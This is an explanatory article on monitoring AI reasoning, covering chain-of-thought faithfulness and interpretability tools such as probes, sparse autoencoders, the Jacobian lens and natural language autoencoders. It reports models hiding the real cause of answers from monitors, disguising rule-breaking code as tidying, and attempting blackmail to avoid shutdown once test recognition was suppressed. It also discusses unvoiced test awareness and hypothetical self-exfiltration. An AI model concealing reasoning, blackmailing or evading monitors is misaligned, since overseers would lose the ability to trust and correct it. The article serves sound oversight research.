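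Sheffield and colleagues use a rule based on how the model was trained. A step counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce something people understand at that point, such as text, code or images. The model must also still be limited to tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining, and developers must not have retrained it to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Invented symbols and blends of several words' activations don't count as readable.

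A developer can apply this rule before training starts, when it is still easy to choose another design. The drawback is that ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the result, so a model's chain of thought still counts as readable even if it drifts into gibberish during training. The researchers accept this and recommend measuring legibility separately.

The rule can also give too high a count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, runs two small normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers, and each routine adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But each routine handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this overcounting a flaw in their definition.

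DiffusionGemma, a Google model, shows how much the choice can matter. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the words it is considering there. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's depth both ways and compares the results with the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based.

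| Model | Upper bound on depth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes the model makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.

Engels and colleagues then tested which assumption was closer to the truth. At every revision, they reduced the blended numbers to either the eight most probable tokens at each position or only the tokens with a probability above 3%. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In 800 responses to real users' prompts, the tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or at a similar word. The eight-token version included many tokens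 that made no sense, because late in the process the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are arbitrary.

This is good evidence that little hidden reasoning passes between revisions in this model. The process is still not easy to follow, because any word can change at any revision and later words can influence earlier ones. The result also depends on how Google trained the model, and Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make a similar model's blends much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as deep, because its blends are not tokens from pretraining. They doubt that interpretability can fully replace readable text as models grow. Their stricter rule seems safer for deciding which design to train next, because the test that gave the reassuring result can be run only once the model exists.

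### Measured ability without written reasoning

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it could do without writing it down, but most models probably fall well short of that limit. Evaluators can measure actual ability by making a model answer without writing out its reasoning. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems to solve in a single pass. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

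The institute had little time for testing and warns that the figure may be too high if Astra was trained on some of the problems. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. Some of these tasks required the model to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't have written out its working in the reply.

The cause of the jump is unclear. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a 2023 model. The Redwood researchers think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. But a model can improve at silent reasoning without becoming deeper, and developers have trained models to do several written steps in a single pass. The ninefold rise in the time horizon is hard to attribute to depth alone,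 although nobody has established how the two should be related.

OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. The ability to solve tasks without written reasoning still matters, because a model that has it may write little or nothing even when it is allowed to reason in writing.

### Strong steering at low depth

Even when its serial steps are limited, a transformer does a vast amount of unreadable arithmetic in parallel in one pass over a long text. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that an ordinary reasoning model and a deeply recurrent one do similar amounts of this arithmetic. They suggest tracking this amount as well, mainly because it would jump if many AI agents began to exchange activations instead of text.

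Much of what a model needs for steering may also require few steps, because the finished model can use a single layer to apply a rule that gradient descent took months to find. Claude 3.5 Haiku's stored addition rules are an example. Planning can also fit into a single pass, as the chess network's look-ahead and Haiku's rhymes showed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve some general planning problems. That should make it hard for a model to devise a long and unfamiliar scheme without writing it down, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of itself on its developer's computers. Low opaque depth offers little protection against aims that a model can pursue by habit, such as a slight preference for options that make people depend on it, because the model can apply the preference afresh to each choice,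 in any field, without a written plan.

### When written reasoning omits the cause

A model may write a long chain of thought and still leave out what drove its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. To test this, they can add a hint or other text to a prompt, check whether it changes the model's answers, and then ask a monitor to detect that influence by reading the chain of thought.

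OpenAI tested Astra with a suite of such evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. Some use added hints. Others ask the monitor which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears:

$$\text{score} = \text{share caught} \times \text{share cleared}$$

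A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. In these tests, monitors generally do better when the chain of thought is longer, and they do much better with access to it than with the model's actions alone.

Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less. It produced more empty or nearly empty chains of thought and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests the gap largely closed when both models wrote more.

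In two tests it did not close. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason for them. But in one of these tests, which used health questions and a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In an impossible coding task, Astra tended to describe a workaround that broke the rules as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol said more openly that it was getting around a constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the effect on an inspector is similar, because the stated reason is plausible and the real influence is missing.

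In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. The improvement may well be real, but the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misaligned responses, because a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions also generally did worse on Astra in the other tests.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Its control increased during reinforcement learning and correlated with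 its ability to answer without reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by grading the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that changes in the model's design did not cause it.

Such control is less dangerous when a task requires written reasoning. Brown-Cohen et al. cite two 2025 studies, by Emmons et al. and Deng et al., in which models needed a chain of thought to do the tasks well. The models struggled to hide the relevant reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI likewise found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

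Another check is to reword a model's reasoning. If the reasoning depends only on the ordinary meaning of the words, a paraphrase should work as well. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can moderately reduce performance, partly because it removes expressions of doubt that help the model. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a pretrained model on either the original chains of thought from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, or paraphrases of them. The two versions performed about equally well. This suggests that most of the useful content was in the plain meaning, but the experiment would not reveal a hidden message that the model used only rarely.

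Current models fail to hide long reasoning, but this limit is not permanent. Transformers can in principle hide computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who fine-tuned a model to do this would eventually succeed.

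## Reading concepts from a model's activations

If a model's written reasoning leaves out what drove an answer, inspectors can still examine its activations, but they need a way to translate those numbers into concepts. Some methods look for one property chosen in advance. Others list whatever concepts they can find, which makes them better for finding an internal objective, because nobody knows beforehand what it is.

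### Probes

A probe, like those in the grid-world and Sokoban experiments, answers one question about an activation. A linear probe takes the list of numbers h from one layer, at one position in the text, and turns it into the probability that a property is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds b. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. To train a probe for Spanish, for example, researchers collect activations from texts in Spanish and in other languages, then adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels. A quicker method is to average each group's activations and use the difference between the averages as w, much as Haseeb and Tahir did to find a direction for misaligned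 answers.

Probes take little enough compute to run on every token, but they need labelled examples. To train a probe for a hidden objective, researchers would need some texts in which the model is pursuing it and some in which it isn't, and anyone who could sort texts that way would already have found the objective. A probe can also learn the wrong property. For example, a probe trained to detect Spanish may respond to football instead if most of the Spanish training texts are about football.

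Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. When a model processes a contract, its activations may encode that the author is probably a lawyer, and a probe may detect this even if no later layer uses it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. It clearly did in the Sokoban network, and much less clearly in the grid world.

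### Superposition

Inspectors need labels because a single number in the residual stream responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

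A rough calculation shows how the error in measuring one concept grows with the number of other active concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A measurement of one concept therefore also picks up about 1/64 of each of the others. These errors partly cancel, so k other concepts of equal strength produce a total error of about √k/64. If the true signal is 1, the error is about 0.08 with 25 other concepts and about 1 with 4,096.

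### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions without labelled examples. It takes an activation h, computes the strengths f of a large number of features, and uses them to rebuild the activation as ĥ:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The matrices W and the constants b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part penalises feature strength, with weight λ, so training favours reconstructions that use few features. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce this penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. After training, researchers label each feature by reading the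 texts on which it is most active. They found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o this way.

The method's best-known failures also come from its loss. The reconstruction is never perfect, because representing a weak or rare concept may increase the penalty on feature strength by more than it reduces the error. Lindsey and colleagues needed correction terms in their attribution graphs for a similar reason. An objective that is only faintly active in any one context could remain in the part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct, where no feature would reveal it.

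A larger dictionary may also split features, replacing one for legal text with separate ones for contracts, statutes and court rulings. No dictionary size gives the "true" list of concepts. Splitting can make a cross-domain objective harder to find, because a preference for making people depend on the model could appear as one feature in programming, another in hiring and a third in contracts, with nothing to show that they are related.

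Other features are inactive on some text that fits their labels. Suppose the directions for "animal" and "dog" are at right angles, and a text about a dog contains both at strength 1. The sparsity penalty for using both features is 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that has absorbed the animal direction, which leaves the "animal" feature inactive on text about dogs. An inspector who trusts the "animal" label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented an animal. Researchers had described both splitting and absorption by 2024.

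Since then, researchers have argued about whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering a model towards a given concept and found that simple baselines, such as asking for the concept in the prompt, outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. When they used labelled examples to choose and label features, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as the benchmark's fine-tuning method. This suggests that much of the weakness came from picking the wrong features or mislabelling them. But this fix only works if researchers already know which concept to look for, and the main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they could find concepts nobody had thought of.

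### How the Jacobian lens works

The words in a model's vocabulary are another set of ready-made labels. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output stage to an intermediate activation, as Sandmann and colleagues did with chess moves. This works well in the last layers, but earlier layers may use different directions for the same concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference.

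A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final layer for a tiny change in one number of an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues computed these slopes on 1,000 texts, from each position t to the same position and all later ones t′, and averaged them to get one table for each layer ℓ:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

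To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual output stage:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U turns them into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Each word also has its own direction at each layer.

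Averaging over contexts distinguishes a pattern's general tendency to raise a word's score from an effect specific to one text. Suppose one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of ten contexts, and another raises it by 5 in one context and has no effect in the other nine. The first has an average effect of 2 and the second 0.5, so the lens gives more weight to the first.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged slopes to the best linear prediction of the model's coming outputs. If activations h followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a result known as Stein's lemma would make the two identical for any smooth output y:

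$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope from ordinary linear regression. Real activations are not Gaussian and the later layers are nonlinear, so the lens is an approximation, and its accuracy varies.

The method can still show the intermediate steps of a calculation that the model never writes out. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The tuned lens, an earlier method trained to predict the model's output, tended to skip such steps and show only the answer.

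### One format for many tasks

Gurnee and colleagues make a larger claim, which borrows from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces it with the example that people can describe and reason with a deliberate plan about where to shop, but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. According to global workspace theory, information becomes accessible in this way when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read.

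Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts the lens picks up play a similar role in Claude models. They define "J-space" as everything one can build by adding a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. It seems to serve as a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. The lens gives mostly noise before that range and mostly the next word after it. J-space also has a small capacity. When a model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far appeared in the lens at any one point.

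The model's weights appear suited to this format. In the middle layers, the multilayer perceptrons amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a few attention heads specialise in copying them from one position to another. In one experiment, researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials. After they switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy lens directions best, the rate fell to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads caused no drop.

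If the claim is right, J-space is a good place to look for a cross-domain objective. In the earlier example, a model writes software, screens applicants and drafts contracts. If an objective of making people depend on the model guides all three tasks, the simplest arrangement would be one shared representation that the circuits for each task can read. An inspector could then look for the same few words in the lens during all three tasks, without first working out how the model does each one.

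### Swapping one concept for another

Whether circuits really share these representations is a causal question, and Gurnee and colleagues tested it by exchanging one concept for another. They measured how much of each concept's direction an activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the original concept and its replacement, and c_s and c_t are the amounts of each. The swap turns an activation with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" into one with 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider". When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After this swap it answered 6, although the question names neither animal. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with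 Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the concepts took effect at a clearly earlier depth than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. If the concept swap had worked only because the "ant" direction contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

To test whether one representation serves several tasks, the researchers made the same swap in the model's activations on prompts that asked for different facts. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. The format is therefore shared across tasks but far from universal. Most failures occurred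 when the original concept was already weak in the lens, especially with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

The swaps also show that a model can represent information without using it for a given task. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After a swap to "French", the model identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have used some other record of the language, so an inspector who saw "Spanish" in the lens would have been wrong to think that this representation was guiding the text.

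Probes pick up a good deal of information that the model doesn't use. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the missing concept by averaging activations, then split the probe's direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping along it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping along the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the lens part from changing as a result. A probe could therefore be very accurate even if most of what it reads has little effect on the model's reasoning.

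### Suppressing the workspace

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it was much worse than the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text and the workspace didn't have to hold them.

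A habit that influences every task could therefore operate without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character count appeared in the lens unless someone asked for it. A preference for options that make people depend on the model could be absent from the lens in the same way, if training had exercised it often enough. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about misaligned behaviour in general and do not consider monitoring J-space sufficient.

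A model has only partial control over the thoughts that do pass through the workspace. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 such concepts, the forbidden one reached the top five words in the lens at some point in nearly every trial. This is encouraging for inspectors, but the instruction itself named the concept, and merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the lens almost as effectively as telling the model to concentrate on it. A model might find it easier to keep its own plan out of the lens.

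Training can also put concepts into the workspace on purpose. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations suited to the task. They never trained it on how to continue the tasks. They then tested it, without interruptions, in 100 role-plays that instructed it to deceive the user, for instance as a medical consultant or a legal assistant. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more active in the lens. Removing their directions raised the score only to 0.23, so part of the change had another source. Still, a small set of shared concepts can influence behaviour in several fields at once, and a harmful set might do the same.

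### Removing the recognition of a test

Researchers can use the same technique to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

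| | Unaltered model | After removing test-related directions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But in most of the altered runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about this result in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. Removing these directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may reason differently from then on. The effect might therefore come from a change in what the model could say rather than in what it had silently recognised. Nanda still thinks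 there is a real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. At the altered model's rate of 7%, one would expect about four attempts in that many runs.

### Criticism of the lens

Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But Nanda thinks the lens only approximates that memory, and expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. Nanda therefore recommends using it to suggest hypotheses, which must then be checked with other methods. In one audit, for example, Opus 4.5 was given fabricated search results and ignored them without saying why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested an explanation that Nanda would not have thought of on a first reading.

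An amateur replication on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the older logit lens ranked the word the model was about to write. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and in 22 of 23 in the medium version, where the exception was close to a tie. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should have been one of its strengths. A trimmed version of it appeared to do better in seven layers, but only because it produced commas, spaces and other common tokens whatever the text.

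These models have 124 million and 355 million weights, far fewer than current ones, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Predicting the output is also a poor test of a tool for finding concepts that the model doesn't write. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a workspace. Because of this failure, anyone using the lens on a new model should first check that it recovers known intermediate steps, but the failure doesn't undermine the results on Claude.

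Wang and Reid (2026) made such checks on Mamba models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. In Mamba-2, a lens fitted to the hidden state recovered known intermediate concepts better than a lens on the residual stream in all six groups of tasks. On arithmetic with several operations, the hidden-state lens scored 0.795 out of 1 and the residual-stream lens scored 0.460. Changing the models' conclusions was harder. With an improved editing method, the models often wrote the new concept itself instead of reasoning from it, like a person who is asked what language is spoken in an unnamed country and answers "Mexico" instead of "Spanish". Lens directions represent words that a model might say, so an edit along one of them may change what the model says without changing its reasoning. Nanda's doubt about the blackmail experiment comes from the same ambiguity.

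The basic lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text for a model to read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Single tokens also differ between models. Qwen's vocabulary includes single-token Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's team found that these appear in the lens when the model reads an ambiguous sentence. An English-based vocabulary might have no single token for the same state.

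A list of words also does not show how the concepts are related. An inspector who saw "user", "depend" and "AI" during a contract task could not tell whether the model was trying to increase the user's dependence, was trying to reduce it, or had merely noticed it. Gurnee and colleagues describe a way to derive directions for longer phrases, but the result would still be a list, with no grammar connecting the phrases.

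Some of the noise is easier to remove. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version called the J++ lens. In the original, every position in the 1,000 texts counts equally, and some contribute slopes so noisy that they spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster k, and combines them with learned weights α:

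$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_k \alpha_k J_{\ell,k}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and adopts a change from another variant, the R-lens, which reduces the errors that build up when slopes are computed back through many layers. This change matters most in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model had no readable concepts or the lens was failing. The lens was at least part of the problem, since at the word "Verona" the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the original lens ranks it below 1,000th. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor, but they present this as an early result, and the readout still consists of single tokens.

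A separate dispute concerns consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and their colleagues see many close parallels with the brain. But they point out that the brain sustains its workspace with recurrent activity, which a transformer largely lacks. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* criticises J-space as an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. An inspector looking for an objective needs only the functional claim that many circuits use the same representations, which the swaps support whether or not the model is conscious.

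### Looking for recognition that a model does not mention

Inspectors face a harder task when they use these tools to detect something a model has not said in a particular conversation. Evaluation awareness is an urgent case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

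To check a detector, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models. In the documents, these models put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. The researchers then trained Qwen not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning. When told in a prompt that it belonged to this family, Qwen put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of its answers to ordinary users' messages.

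The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None was reliable, and the methods did not consistently beat chance. The case was meant to be easy because the model relied on conspicuous cues, such as the format of an exam question.

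The sign is an imperfect record of what the model recognised. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was in a test raised the rate of the sign from 5.0% to 94.3%. In scenarios where the model acts as an agent, the same statement produced the sign in only 0.4% of runs. A detector that correctly found recognition in the runs without the sign would have been scored as wrong. The researchers had also fitted every detector to the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have moved the relevant directions. Even so, an inspector who sees no test-related words in the lens has little reason to conclude that the model takes the situation to be real.

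## Training a model to describe activations in words

A list of words from the Jacobian lens doesn't show how the concepts are related, but a sentence could. Language models are good at writing sentences, so researchers have trained copies of these models to take activations as input and describe them in words.

### Answering questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned from labelled examples to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models, each time by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone, and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation v from the model under study, rescale it, and add it to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

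$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added part is always as long as h itself.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers a question about instructions the model has received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers a yes-or-no question about a text. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The researchers know the right answer in every case.

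Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although its training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

The secret word matters because it never appears in the text. If it did, an oracle might succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing what the model was reading from the activation and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate. In another test that rules out text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle correctly stated facts such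 as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. It can therefore read some knowledge that exists only in the weights, but most of its answers were wrong. Its training did not teach it to express doubt, so it often answers even when its confidence is low.

### From an activation to text and back

An oracle also needs a question, and the question may suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build each NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The other, the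 reconstructor, includes only the layers up to the one h came from. It takes only the explanation as input and produces an estimate of h. If the explanation leaves out something important, the estimate should be less accurate.

Training minimises the average squared error, where R(z) is the reconstructor's output:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

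$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the reconstruction}}{\text{error of guessing the average}}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

The verbaliser begins as an ordinary language model, and it writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each one by guessing what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial training, the pair typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

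Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser, because gradients can't pass directly through its choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. Suppose four explanations give errors of 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10. The average is 0.15, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. On the same batch, the reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to rebuild the activations from these explanations. A penalty for straying too far from the warm-start model helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

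An NLA explains an activation without being asked a question, so its explanation can contain something that nobody thought to ask about. For example, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to trace unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 percentage points. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two methods on the same activations. Monitors were somewhat worse at picking out the true account when they read an oracle's answer than when they read an NLA's explanation. The two texts shared only a minority of their concepts, so at least one of them must leave out or invent a lot.

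NLAs take a lot of compute to run because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This works better when the information is spread across many tokens. Secret words showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens hid them. Averaging made it easier to find signs that the model had invented a result, because those signs ran through the whole invented passage. An objective that stayed active throughout a task should also be detectable after averaging, but one that influenced only a few decisive tokens might not be.

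### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so it can also test an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the explanation, rebuild an activation from both versions, and add the difference to the original model's activation:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

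Here α sets the strength of the change. If the explanation describes something the model uses, its behaviour should change to match the edit.

They first returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation, then steered the model only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

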